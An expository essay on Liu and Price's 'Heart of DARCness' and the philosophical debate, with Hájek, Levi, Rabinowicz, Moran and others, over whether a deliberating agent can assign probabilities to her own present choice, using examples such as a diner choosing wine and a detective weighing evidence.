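# Liu and Price's "Heart of DARCness": can you assign a probability to your own choice while you are making it?

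## The question and the arguments from betting

Philosophers of probability disagree about whether a person can have a degree of confidence that she will do something while she is still deciding whether to do it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) considers a diner choosing between red and white wine. Suppose she leans towards red but has not decided. A friend who knows her habits can be 70% confident that she will drink red, and so could she that afternoon, before she thought about it. Some philosophers hold that once she starts to choose, she can no longer have a degree of confidence about her choice, or cannot rationally have one. Hájek sees no reason why she should give up the one she had.

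The 70% is a *credence*, a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. An *act credence* is an agent's credence that she will perform an act she is now deciding about. Hájek calls this an "option-credence". On the standard Bayesian view, credences obey the probability calculus and change by *conditionalization*, which means that when you learn E, your new credence in X should equal your old credence in X given E. If the diner's credence in red was 0.5 this afternoon, and 0.8 given that the kitchen has only beef, then it should become 0.8 when she learns that the kitchen has only beef and learns nothing else. These rules also apply to propositions about one's own acts, and Hájek objects that a ban on act credences would make credences vanish without new evidence.

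The philosopher Isaac Levi held that you cannot assign a probability to your own choice while you are making it, or in his words, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek finds "prediction" too narrow a word. Someone who gives each ticket in a lottery one chance in a million predicts no winner, yet she has a credence about every ticket. He therefore renamed the claim "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", or the DARC thesis. Yang Liu and Huw Price answer him in *Heart of DARCness* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy* 97, 2019), where they defend a core version of the thesis. They argue, first, that deliberation is a kind of updating, and that any updating that takes time leaves a harmless interval in which the agent has no current credence. Second, if an agent is someone who takes responsibility for what she does, they find a deeper reason for the missing credence in the "transparency"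 of first-person thought, meaning that she settles what she will do by considering what to do. Third, the thesis is false on some understandings of "credence", "agent" and "deliberation", so some of the disputants may be talking past one another.

### What the thesis forbids

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the slogan. The weak thesis is that an agent who is making a choice does not assign a probability of one or zero to any of her options. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all. A diner who is 70% confident that she will drink red, and is still choosing, is a counterexample to the strong thesis but not to the weak one. The weak thesis has been more widely accepted. If the diner is already certain that she will drink red, it is hard to see what she has left to decide.

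Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, corrects this wording of the weak thesis on two points. The first, which he admits is a quibble, is that the diner can be certain, while she deliberates, that she will take exactly one of the wines on the list. The second, more substantial point is that a probability of zero does not always mean that the agent has ruled something out. In an endless run of fair coin tosses, the probability that the share of heads will fail to settle at one half is zero, but it is still possible. Levi therefore restates the weak thesis as the claim that a deliberating agent should regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning one compatible with everything she fully believes.

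Both theses concern only the agent's own present choice. The friend across the table may have a credence about the diner's wine, and the diner may have one about what she will drink next Tuesday. Levi says explicitly that an agent can take the same predictive attitude to her later choices as to other people's. Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, was stricter and ruled out probabilities for one's future acts too. He explains that if he says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that he is unlikely to face a situation in which shorts would be the best choice, such as a freak warm spell or an offer of 1,000 marks. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn later changed his mind and allowed such probabilities. Defenders of the thesis now agree that it applies only to the present choice.

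### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn thought that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assign subjective probabilities to things under one's own control. He tries to argue for this by starting from the usual way of measuring credences, which is by bets. If you would pay at most 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 in the event of rain, your *fair betting rate* for rain is 0.7, the highest price divided by the prize, and this rate counts as your credence. The method works for rain because you have no control over the weather.

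Suppose red is worth 10 to the diner and white 8, with bets measured on the same scale. Someone offers her a bet that pays 5 if she drinks red. If she buys it and drinks red, she ends up with 15 minus the price. If she declines it, the best she can do is 10. So the bet is worth buying at any price below 5, and her betting rate for red is 5 divided by 5, which is 1. Her supposed credence of 0.7 did not enter the calculation, so the rate would still be 1 if her credence were 0.2. Levi's point is that the betting rate is always 1 for an option that the agent prefers and can simply choose.

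Bets on the wine she likes less illustrate Spohn's point. If a bet on white costs 1 and pays 5, she should take it and drink white, because she ends up with 8 + 5 − 1 = 12, which beats the 10 she gets from red without a bet. If the bet costs 0.1 and pays 2, she should refuse it, because drinking white would leave her with only 8 + 2 − 0.1 = 9.9. Yet the refused bet returns twenty times its price and the accepted bet only five times. Read as evidence of her credence in white, the two answers contradict each other, because accepting the first bet implies a credence of at least 0.2 and refusing the second implies one of at most 0.05. Her answers actually depend on whether the net gain from the bet exceeds the 2 units by which she prefers red.

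Her betting rates for white raise a further problem. With a prize of 5 she would pay up to 3, a rate of 0.6, and with a prize of 20 she would pay up to 18, a rate of 0.9, so she has no single rate for white. With a prize of 5, her rates for the two wines also add up to 1.6, whereas credences in two exclusive and exhaustive possibilities must add up to 1. Rabinowicz sees a similar problem for Levi when two options tie, because the same reasoning then gives a rate of 1 for each. Levi answers that no rational agent would pay the full prize for both bets. That is true of someone who buys them together, but a betting rate concerns each bet separately, so Rabinowicz's complaint seems right. It doesn't undermine the strong thesis, though, because such inconsistent rates are one more sign that the bets don't measure a credence.

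Liu and Price reach the same result from the foundations of the subject. In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), they go back to the model that Frank Ramsey set out in 1926, in which a credence simply is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. Ramsey thought of betting broadly. Someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run. Write G(p, α, β) for a gamble that yields α if p is true and β if it is not. If the agent's preferences among such gambles are coherent, there is a probability function P and a utility function U such that the value of each gamble is

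P(p) × U(α) + (1 − P(p)) × U(β).

Choosing red can itself be such a gamble. Say the bottle is worth 12 if sound and 2 if corked, and the diner's credence that it is sound is 0.8. Then red is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, as before. To find her credence that she will choose red, the model needs a further gamble, one whose payoff depends on whether she chooses red. Let it pay 5 if she does and nothing if she does not. She now has four combinations open to her:

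| | Accepts the further gamble | Declines it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses red | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 |
| Chooses white | 8 | 8 |

Her credence that the bottle is sound helps determine these values, but the table includes no credence that she will choose red. The extra gamble only adds 5 to the value of choosing red.

Liu and Price compare Ramsey's model to a bank of switches that the agent can set as she likes, and from whose settings an observer works out what she believes and wants. Because the settings are the observer's data, there is no uncertainty about them left to measure once they are in. Liu and Price find the same idea in Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that one's own possible action is "something it is within our power to make true or false", and so not something whose truth one is trying to discover. So within Ramsey's model, the strong thesis holds for present choices. Liu and Price see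 no such difficulty in a bet on what the diner will drink next Tuesday, and Ramsey himself allowed that one can wonder about one's future conduct as about any other fact.

### Levi's argument from vacuity

Levi draws a further consequence from the betting rate of 1. If betting rates are credences, the diner who prefers red is certain that she will choose it. On the weak thesis, an option is open to her only if she regards it as a serious possibility. She no longer regards white as one, so red is her only option. A principle such as "choose the wine with the higher expected utility" then has nothing to rule out, because white is already excluded. If a rosé ties with the red, similar reasoning makes her certain that she will drink one or the other, and white is again excluded. In every decision, such principles would permit every available option. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account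 of rational choice", and he gives up act credences to avoid it.

He claims less for the argument than his critics sometimes suppose. It depends on equating credences with fair betting rates, and Levi concedes that an agent who drops the equation can have act credences without contradicting herself. They would then be idle, in his view, since credences earn their keep by helping to calculate expected values. (Spohn has a separate argument that act credences play no part in choice.)

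Hájek makes several objections to the vacuity argument. He says a rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, because her evidence about this is never complete and, even if she is rational now, she may stop being so before the waiter comes. Even if she is certain, she may not yet know which option is rational, and she is deliberating to find out. A diner who is sure that she will pick the better wine, and 70% confident that the red is better, ought to be 70% confident that she will pick the red. One could reply on Levi's behalf that an ideally rational agent sees at once which option is best. But Hájek points out that such an agent has no need to deliberate, so a thesis about deliberation would have nothing to apply to.

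To observers of ordinary choice, this seems the most damaging of Hájek's replies, because Levi's argument begins with an agent who already strictly prefers one option. That agent is like a diner who has finished comparing the wines and has only to order, but when most people speak of deliberation, they have in mind a diner who is still comparing them. Hájek also denies that certainty takes an option away. When you are sure that you will order the red, you are still able to order the white, and a principle of choice can still be useful by confirming that the red is better.

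### Are credences betting rates?

Rabinowicz first criticizes the betting arguments for assuming that the agent will follow through. If the diner buys the bet on white for 1, she ends up with 12 if she then drinks white, but only 9 if she drinks red. She does better to decline the bet unless she thinks it more than one-third likely that she will follow through. To be certain of following through, she must be certain that she is rational. But if she is certain of that and can work out which option is best, she will be certain what she will do, which contradicts the weak thesis. Levi answers that the bet and the wine form one package. He says the diner can choose outright to "buy the bet and drink white", and that if she has this option, she cannot doubt that choosing it will bring it about.

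Rabinowicz also builds a version of Spohn's argument that does not rely on the certainty. The offer of a bet on white gives the diner a new reason to drink white, so it would change the probability that the bet was meant to measure. This argument risks ruling out probabilities for her future choices too, since a bet on next Tuesday's wine also gives her a reason to drink it next Tuesday. (Hájek has a similar complaint about Spohn's original argument, in which he finds no mention of deliberation.) Rabinowicz considers avoiding this problem by imagining that she forgets each bet as soon as she has made it. A forgotten bet cannot influence her on Tuesday, but tonight she settles the bet and the wine together, so she has no time to forget. He accepts that if all probabilities are betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for her present options.

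He and Hájek reject the "if". Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, because he does so every night. But if he placed a bet that paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would collapse, and he pictures himself pounding his pillow at five in the morning. So a bet can disturb the credence it is supposed to measure, and credences cannot in general be betting rates. The example removes a premise that Levi and Spohn need, but it does less to show that act credences exist. Everyone agrees that Hájek had a credence about falling asleep before the bet, but the dispute is about whether the deliberating diner has one about her choice of wine.

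Rabinowicz tries to restore some link with betting. Suppose the diner commits herself to a bet on red without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it, and has no idea which is more likely. The commitment then gives her no motive to drink red or to avoid it. If her credence in red is 0.7 and the prize is 5, then to her, buying the bet is worth 3.5 minus the price, and selling it is worth the price minus 3.5. A cautious agent, who judges the commitment by the worse of the two prospects, accepts only at a price of 3.5, and dividing 3.5 by 5 recovers the credence of 0.7. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare and that the method has little practical promise. The method also assumes that the diner has a credence in red, so it could measure an act credence but not establish that she has one.

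Liu and Price accept Rabinowicz's conclusion if he means only that one can extend Ramsey's model to include act credences, which they say is easy. Suppose the diner has a phone whose assistant estimates from her past orders what she will drink, and we use its estimate wherever she has no credence of her own. The diner and phone together then have a credence of, say, 0.7 that she will choose red, while the diner alone, as Ramsey's model describes her, still has none. No bet can settle whether the diner alone or the diner with her phone counts as the agent.

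## Missing credences as a by-product of updating

Hájek has other objections to the DARC thesis that don't depend on how anyone measures a credence. He thinks the gaps it leaves in an agent's credences would cause trouble throughout Bayesian theory.

### The gaps Hájek objects to

Suppose the diner is 50% confident at lunchtime that she will drink red tonight. At 7 pm she opens the wine list and starts to deliberate, and at 7.10 she settles on red. Defenders of the thesis allow her a credence of 0.5 at lunchtime and one close to 1 at 7.10, but none while she deliberates. Hájek points out that she neither loses the first credence nor gains the second by conditionalization. Opening the wine list gives her no evidence about which wine she will drink. And at 7.10 she has no credence in red to update. The usual formula for conditionalizing divides by your old credence in what you have learned,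 and here she has none. The changes even break a weaker rule, that credences should change only on the basis of evidence. Rabinowicz had already made a similar complaint. At 7 pm the diner may still have all the evidence behind her lunchtime estimate and remember how she reached it, so it is hard to see why she should give it up.

The second objection uses Bas van Fraassen's 1984 Reflection Principle, which says that your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you think tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave you 90% or 30% confident of rain, you should be 60% confident today. At lunchtime the diner has a credence of 1/2 in red, and she knows she will be deliberating at 7 pm. According to the DARC thesis, she will have no credence in red then, so there is nothing to average, and by Reflection she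 should have no credence at lunchtime either. But defenders of the thesis say her lunchtime credence is fine.

The gaps also spread. Hájek imagines that he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he were 30% confident that she will be worried, he would have to be 30% confident that he will go to Iraq. So the thesis rules out a credence about his wife's worrying too. Loosening the link doesn't help. Rabinowicz gives a formula for any event E whose probability depends on whether the agent does A:

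P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] ÷ [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].

Suppose Hájek thinks his wife is 90% likely to worry if he goes to Iraq, 10% if he goes to Italy, and 30% overall. Then his credence that he will go to Iraq must be (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25. In another of his examples, he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food and believes that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. If he can't have a credence about his current choice, he can't have one about next Tuesday's dinner either, although defenders of the thesis usually allow credences about later choices. Hájek grants that they can accept all this, but says they should realize how far the missing credences extend.

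His simplest objection is that someone who is deliberating is uncertain what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. So unless there is a good argument to the contrary, we should assume that she may assign probabilities to her options.

### Arrivals boards, line calls and Miss Marple

Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common and harmless. An old-fashioned airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are spinning. When a tennis player challenges a line call, as Lleyton Hewitt did at the 2016 Hopman Cup, there is no verdict on the ball until the Hawk-Eye tracking system rules. You may remember what the board last showed or what the line judge called, but normally you should wait for the update before acting. Liu and Price call this a *benign updating gap*, or BUG, and any system that takes time to update will have them. Since they count deliberation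 as updating, the missing act credence may be another BUG.

Liu and Price's main example is a detective called Marple. She updates by conditionalization but, like any real person, needs time to do it. Until lunch she was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered evidence that she considers relevant, and she is now pacing the garden, thinking about it. If a constable reports that Miss Marple "is 75% confident", he misleads his superior, because that was her view before lunch. But he has no other figure to report, since nobody yet knows what she will think when she comes in for tea.

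All four objections also apply to Marple. Her 75% credence lapses after lunch and a new one appears at teatime, and neither change is by itself a conditionalization. If she knew in the morning that she would spend the afternoon weighing new evidence, Reflection implies that she should have had no credence in the morning either. If she believes that a guilty butler would probably kill again, she temporarily has no credence in a second murder either. And she is uncertain all afternoon whether the butler did it, although no number describes her uncertainty. Since there is nothing wrong with Marple, Liu and Price conclude that the fault lies with models in which updating takes no time, and they blame a "mindlessly literal" reading of the Bayesian rules. One could object that Marple doesn't violate Reflection because it only covers credences that exist, but they answer that the diner then wouldn't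 violate it either.

This reply works well against the first two objections, and for conditionalization it can be put more mildly than they put it. We can read the rule as a comparison between the credences before an update and those after it, however long the update takes. Suppose that in the morning Marple's credence in the butler's guilt, given what she was about to find, was 0.2. If she comes in to tea with a credence of 0.2, she has conditionalized. The diner can conditionalize in the same way. At lunchtime she was nearly certain that she would drink red if she decided on red. At 7.10 she learns that she has decided on red, and she becomes nearly certain that she will drink it. The problem about dividing also goes away, because the calculation uses her lunchtime credences. But this doesn't explain why she should have lost her credence at 7 pm.

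### Two machines that decide by chance

Liu and Price use two imaginary machines to suggest an explanation. Partial Dice Head has a coin inside it, and moves left or right depending on how the coin lands. While the coin is in the air, the machine can still assess evidence about the result, and if it knows the coin is fair, it has a credence of 0.5 that it will go left. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its whole processor and tosses that instead, and a small submodule then plugs the processor back in. During the toss, the machine can't assess evidence about anything, so it has no credence about its next move.

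We may be more like Total Dice Head. If choosing takes up the attention we need to weigh evidence about our choice, we can't do both at once. Liu and Price call this hypothesis "Single-Track DARCness". On this hypothesis, the DARC thesis would be true of us only because of how we happen to be built. Partial Dice Head has no such gap in credence, and neither would a person who could divide her attention better. Faster deliberation would shorten the gap, and a phone that predicted the diner's order could fill it.

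They offer no psychological evidence that human choice works like this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Some decisions take weeks. Hájek describes someone choosing between job offers from two universities, who would have plenty of time to stop and estimate which one she will take. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Howard Sobel on what happens when someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we will do. We can switch to that question and find that we already have an opinion. Sobel says that nobody would claim, "except for the sake of maintaining an argument", that the opinion had suddenly appeared.

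The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the diner would lose the credence she already had. Hájek observes that you can have a credence without attending to it. You don't lose your opinion about tomorrow's weather whenever you are busy with something else. So a lack of attention could explain only why she forms no new credence while she chooses.

### Does the old 75% still count?

Marple's 75% could likewise stay in her memory all afternoon, marked as under review, until she replaces it. Liu and Price welcome this suggestion. A model of Marple can include records of her earlier credences, just as an arrivals board could store its previous display. Liu and Price regard whether to call such a record a "credence" as a choice of terminology. They would rather find out what is special about deliberating agents that might make it useful to say that they have none.

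Others have described act credences that survive deliberation but lose their usual role. Levi calls such idle credences a "useless epiphenomenon". Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies to Hájek that act credences survive but have a different relevance for the person choosing. A smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail should use this to plan her own attempt, for instance by finding people to support her, rather than treat failure as outside her control, like losing a lottery. Hájek reports that Price suggested in a 2015 talk that act credences are "muted" during deliberation, meaning that they don't guide the decision as they normally would. Hájek answers that a muted credence is still a credence, so the suggestion is a retreat from the thesis. But he also notes that it is hard to say what a muted credence is on a functionalist view, where a state counts as a credence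 because of what it does. This helps his opponents, because a functionalist could deny that Marple's stored 75% is a credence at all.

Marple may also have a more up-to-date credence than the one in her memory. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Julia Staffel distinguishes the "terminal" credence that ends a piece of reasoning from the "transitional" ones along the way. In one of her examples, a detective called Fletcher is at first 90% confident that Fred is a murderer. She goes over the same evidence more carefully, notices that parts of it don't fit, and ends up only 2% confident. Staffel says people are reluctant to report transitional credences and would often rather say "I can't tell yet". But they will act on them if they have to. In another of her examples, a logic student becomes 80% confident that a formula is a tautology, runs out of time while checking,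 and writes down "tautology".

On this view, Marple has an unsettled credence as she walks round the garden, and she would rely on it if she had to decide at three o'clock whether to let the butler leave. The constable's report is misleading because it gives the wrong credence, or gives a provisional one as if it were settled. If Staffel is right, the Marple example supports the strong thesis less than it seems to. The diner would likewise lack a settled credence about her choice, but Hájek could agree with that.

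### Evidence and decisions

Liu and Price admit another imperfection in the analogy. Marple suspends her credence because she has learned something, whereas the diner has only started to choose. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't answer Hájek's complaint about credences that change without evidence, and they defer their answer to their later argument from transparency.

Staffel's examples reduce the difference a little. Fletcher goes from 90% to 2% without collecting any more evidence, so thinking harder can be enough to reopen a question. But she is still thinking about the evidence for who committed the murder. The diner is thinking about which wine would go better with the beef. If it's the red, that is first a reason to drink it, and only then evidence that she will. The two processes also end differently. If Marple concludes that the butler did it, she may be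 wrong, and her conclusion has no effect on whether he did, whereas the diner's decision to drink red normally makes it true that she will.

### Two objections the paper does not answer

*Heart of DARCness* contains no reply to Hájek's point that a deliberating agent can compare the probabilities of her options. While choosing, the diner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink a shot of petrol. If she can make these comparisons, Hájek doesn't see why she couldn't also assign numerical probabilities.

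The Marple analogy can deal with some of these comparisons. However her thinking turns out, Miss Marple knows that the butler is at least as likely to be guilty as to be guilty and left-handed, because the second can't be true without the first. The same reasoning applies to red wine and red wine followed by port. The diner has ruled out petrol, so she can rank it below anything she is still considering. All these rankings are consistent with a credence in red of either 0.9 or 0.2, so she can accept them without having either credence.

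Hájek's other example is harder. While you are still choosing between the two universities, the dean of one raises your salary offer by $10,000, and it seems natural that you immediately become more likely to accept it. Similarly, Marple might find another clue in the garden and think the butler's guilt more likely than she did a minute ago. But then she has an opinion about how likely it is while she is still updating, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that she is between credences. Liu and Price could reply that the raise makes the job more attractive to you, and that only onlookers should treat it as evidence of what you will do. The comparison with Marple doesn't support that reply, because she has no control over whether the butler is guilty.

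The paper also doesn't answer Hájek's objection from the Principal Principle. Roughly, the principle is that if you know the objective chance of something, your credence in it should equal that chance. Suppose the diner learns, while still choosing, that there is a 0.7 chance she will choose red. Her credence should then be 0.7 under the principle, but the DARC thesis implies that she should have no credence in that choice. Hájek adds that the same conflict arises with any expert whose probabilities she trusts.

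Here the comparison with Marple seems to favour Hájek. If an expert she trusted completely told her that, on all the evidence, the butler was 40% likely to be guilty, she could adopt that figure and stop weighing the evidence. Liu and Price themselves say that an arrivals board could have a second screen that shows the latest times while the flaps are spinning. A known chance could supply the diner's missing credence in the same way.

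The tennis example might suit Liu and Price better, but it shows only that a forecast is not a decision, which Hájek never denied. They argue that a phone that predicts Hawk-Eye's ruling is not part of the umpiring system, because it has no authority to decide the point. Similarly, a chance of 0.7 doesn't decide the diner's order for her. But an umpire who is waiting for the ruling can be 70% confident that the ball was in, even though the point is undecided.

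Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes a case in which someone seems to have both. Your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment, so you are confident too. But the decision is momentous, and you haven't made it because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. Hieronymi denies that you must put the prediction aside to decide. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, she says, your trust in your friend's prediction could only grow. This is possible, she argues, because the prediction and the decision answer different questions, whether you will adopt and whether to adopt. Marple has only one question, whether the butler did it, so her new answer has to replace her old one. If the diner has two, she could keep her answer to one while she works on the other.

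## The argument from transparency

Liu and Price also think the diner has two questions, but they argue that she can't pursue one while she is answering the other. They reach this view through another of Hájek's objections. The diner knows her own habits as well as her friend does, and can also notice things her friend can't, such as a slight leaning towards the red, which Hájek calls a "tickle". It seems odd that the friend can have a credence about the order when the diner, who has better evidence, can't. Price argued in 2012 that a deliberating agent has a special authority about her own actions, which overrides anyone's predictions. Hájek answers that such authority is a reason to have a credence, and that if anyone should go without one, it is the friend.

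Miss Marple's case is part of the answer. She knows more than the constable and is rethinking her view because of what she knows. But Liu and Price also want to explain what is special about deciding, so they turn to how people answer questions about their own minds.

### From belief to action

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is strange to say "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't," even though it could easily be true, since people have false beliefs. You can sensibly say the same of someone else, or of yourself yesterday, but not of yourself now. Liu and Price hear a similar clash in "I'm 70% confident that I'll have red, and I'm making up my mind as we speak." The resemblance isn't very close, as many people would find the second sentence quite ordinary, but the usual explanation of why Moore's sentence is strange is important for their argument.

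If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window. You answer a question about your mind by answering one about the weather. In 1969 Roy Edgley called this feature of one's own present thinking "transparency". It doesn't extend to your past beliefs, because you have to search your memory to find out whether you expected rain yesterday.

Richard Moran develops the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), on which Liu and Price rely. He distinguishes two ways of taking the question "Do I believe that P?" Taken as a *theoretical* question, it asks for a fact about your state of mind, which a biographer might also try to establish. Taken as a *deliberative* question, it asks you to make up your mind about P, and you answer it by forming or endorsing a belief. We normally take it as deliberative. Moran argues that nobody could take it only as theoretical, because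 someone who treated all her thoughts as evidence about herself would have no beliefs for the evidence to reveal.

Moran then extends this to action. When the waiter asks the diner what she is going to have, she thinks about the wines and the beef, and doesn't review her past orders. Once she has decided, she knows that she will have red, and the waiter can take her word for it. Her friend may have predicted this too. So on this argument the diner can still know what she will do, because she can find out by deciding.

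Liu and Price call the general thesis DATE, for "Deliberation Annihilates Theoretical Enquiry". The thesis is that while you are deliberating about whether P is true, you can't also inquire theoretically into whether you believe it. They present the DARC thesis as the practical case of DATE, and they answer Hájek's puzzle the same way. The diner has an advantage over her friend, because only she can settle the matter by deciding. But while she is deciding, she can't use her friend's method of working out from the evidence what she will do.

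Transparency about belief doesn't by itself rule out an act credence. Suppose the diner asks herself whether she is 70% confident that she will have red. If belief is transparent, she answers by considering how likely it is that she will have red, and her past orders are good evidence about that. To exclude the credence, Liu and Price need Moran's further claim that she answers "Will I have red?" by considering whether to have it. Moran makes this claim only about "the normal situation of free action", and he allows that a person can sometimes know what he will do purely by prediction.

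### Discovering that the agent is you

Hájek also imagines that you have detailed information about an unnamed agent's options, tastes and habits. Suppose this information makes you 70% confident that she will choose red. Then you discover that she is you. Hájek says it would be odd if your credence suddenly vanished.

Liu and Price first compare discovering that you are the agent to Marple's realizing that the butler is a man she once saw trying on a bowler hat in a shop. She had never suspected that man, and now she has to reconsider both him and the butler. But a referee pointed out that Marple has learned something relevant to the man's guilt, whereas you had already used everything you know about the agent. Their second answer appeals to transparency. The discovery lets you settle the question by deciding, which you couldn't do while you thought the agent was someone else, but you can't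 rely on your earlier evidence while you are deciding. This reply requires only that your credence lapse once you start to deliberate, so until then you could remain 70% confident.

In a harder version, there are two agents, and you are 99.9% sure that you are the first and not the second. Hájek says that to be certain of obeying the DARC thesis, you would have to give up your credences about both. One could reply that how much you lose depends on how likely each agent is to be you. Suppose that, for each agent, you would be 60% confident that she will choose red if you knew that she was someone else. Your credence that the second agent will choose red is then 0.999 × 0.6 plus 0.001 times your missing credence about your own choice. Whatever value you put in for the missing credence, the total lies between 0.5994 and 0.6004, so you lose almost nothing. For the first agent the range is 0.0006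 to 0.9996, which leaves her choice almost completely open, but you are nearly certain that she is you.

### A question about toast

Liu and Price illustrate the argument with a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning, the owner asks whether she will have toast and whether she expects to order it tomorrow. Saying yes to the first question places an order, which the owner can charge her for even if she doesn't eat the toast, while saying yes to the second commits her to nothing. All week she predicts that she will order toast the next day, and each time she doesn't. Finally the owner asks, sarcastically, whether she will have toast and whether she expects to order toast today.

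The new second question might be odd for several practical reasons. The guest may be unable to think about both questions at once. The second question may be pointless, since the answer to the first also answers it. Or her expectation may be changing so quickly while she decides that it isn't worth reporting. Liu and Price accept that these reasons may apply, but they think transparency provides a "categorical" reason, one that doesn't depend on the guest's abilities or on what is worth asking. Once the owner has asked her to decide, the second question repeats the first, and she can answer it only by deciding about the toast.

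The example doesn't clearly favour their explanation over the practical ones. If the guest is still hesitating and the owner wants to know whether to warm up the toaster, "Do you think you'll have some?" is a sensible question and "Probably" is a sensible answer. Liu and Price could take "Probably" to express a tentative decision, since they allow credences that come from deliberating. But the guest might just as well say, "Probably, I usually give in when I smell it." That is a prediction from evidence, and it doesn't sound confused. The owner's sarcastic question seems odd because she asks for a forecast when she could wait for the order.

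### The phone in the guest's pocket

The guest may also have a phone that predicts her breakfast orders. If she can't in principle have a forecast of her own choice while she is making it, how can a phone supply one? Liu and Price reply, on Moran's behalf, that the phone is not part of her. The reason is that it shares no responsibility for her decisions, not that it is in her pocket rather than her head. The owner can hold the guest, but not the phone, to the order. So the phone's forecast is no more the guest's own than a forecast by the owner would be.

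This answer depends on defining an agent, roughly, as whatever takes responsibility for its actions and beliefs. Liu and Price say this notion is familiar in philosophy but don't explore it in detail. They allow that someone could call the guest and her phone together an "extended agent", and they agree that neither DATE nor the DARC thesis applies to such an agent.

The definition excludes the phone from the agent, but it doesn't deal with a guest who reads the forecast and believes it. She is then as responsible for that belief as for any of her others. Groups raise a further difficulty. Hájek finds the DARC thesis especially implausible for them, observing that they deliberate and make decisions, and that people attribute credences to them. Suppose a company's board is debating whether to close a factory while its planning office puts the chance of closure at 70%. The company is responsible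 for both the office's work and the board's decision, so the responsible agent seems to have a forecast of its own choice. Liu and Price could reply that only the board is the agent, but they would then need a reason for excluding the rest of the company.

### Can a credence survive unattended?

Transparency concerns how people answer questions. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, defines it as a norm that relates two questions, and says it does not clearly apply to your relation to your beliefs themselves. He also accepts that people have beliefs they have never thought about, such as the belief that their car is not edible. So even if the diner must answer "What will I have?" by deciding, it doesn't follow that she has no standing opinion about what she will have.

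Hájek makes a similar point about perspectives. Some of his opponents say that deliberating requires a first-person view of yourself while predicting requires a third-person view, and that you can't take both at once, just as you can't see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck and as a rabbit at the same time. Hájek replies that this comparison fits only what you are attending to, and you can still have a credence when you aren't attending to it.

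Moran himself describes a gambler who has two kinds of knowledge about his own conduct. The gambler has decided to stay away from the tables tonight, but his past resolutions have rarely lasted. On reflection, he has to admit that the people who don't believe him are right. Moran says that evidence can be a better guide than decision in a case like this, and that the gambler has lost the ability to know what he will do by deciding it. The gambler has finished deliberating, so the example isn't a direct counterexample to the DARC thesis, but he can plainly intend to stay away while holding an evidence-based opinion that he won't.

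Liu and Price accept that an agent can have credences she isn't attending to. They say DATE excludes only a "reflective, theoretical, evidence-based credence" about an action while deliberating about it. An agent may still have a record of an earlier credence, or one that results from a tentative decision. This protects the thesis from Hájek's point but makes it much weaker. If the diner can keep her 70% credence without attending to it, the strong thesis is false of her. Hájek called Price's "muted" credences a retreat from the DARC thesis, and this seems to be a retreat too.

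In their companion paper, Liu and Price make the bolder claim that by deliberating "we move ourselves out of the evidential space altogether", so that the agent can't choose to go on following the evidence. This would answer the complaint, which the Marple comparison left open, that the diner loses her 70% credence without learning anything. But a norm about how to answer questions doesn't establish that she leaves the evidential space. She may merely stop consulting her old credence, in which case she hasn't lost it and there is nothing to explain. If she does lose it, Liu and Price still have to show why.

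### The runner's track record

Vavova thinks that act credences survive deliberation but bear on it differently from other credences. She borrows two cases from Berislav Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015). In one, a woman who has kept only 30% of her exercise resolutions is considering whether to run a marathon. In the other, she always keeps her resolutions but needs a place in the race, and the lottery for places gives her a 30% chance. A bookie would offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner shouldn't treat them alike, because she can decide to keep training but can't decide to win a lottery. If she treats her record as another lottery, she makes a factual mistake and may cause her own failure.

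If the runner believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. If she believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence. Vavova sketches two responses to this dilemma. The runner's credence that she will give up could be lower than the 70% her record suggests, although this would violate the Principal Principle. Or she could treat her record as weaker evidence than the odds in a lottery. In both cases she still has a credence about what she will do.

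Marušić and Schwenkler are stricter in *Agency and Evidence*. They say that a runner with an 80% chance of following through on a marathon should use this information in planning, perhaps by joining a training group, but shouldn't base a prediction on it. Otherwise she is committed to saying "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't," which they consider incoherent. In their view, reasoning about what is up to you settles the answer, whereas a prediction tries to match an answer that is already fixed. They conclude that your beliefs about such actions don't need adequate evidence. But they also say that the 20% chance of failure can prevent the runner from knowing that she will run, just as a record of mistakes can prevent you from knowing the result of a correct calculation. It is hard to see how she could give the 20% that much weight without having some view about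 how likely she is to fail.

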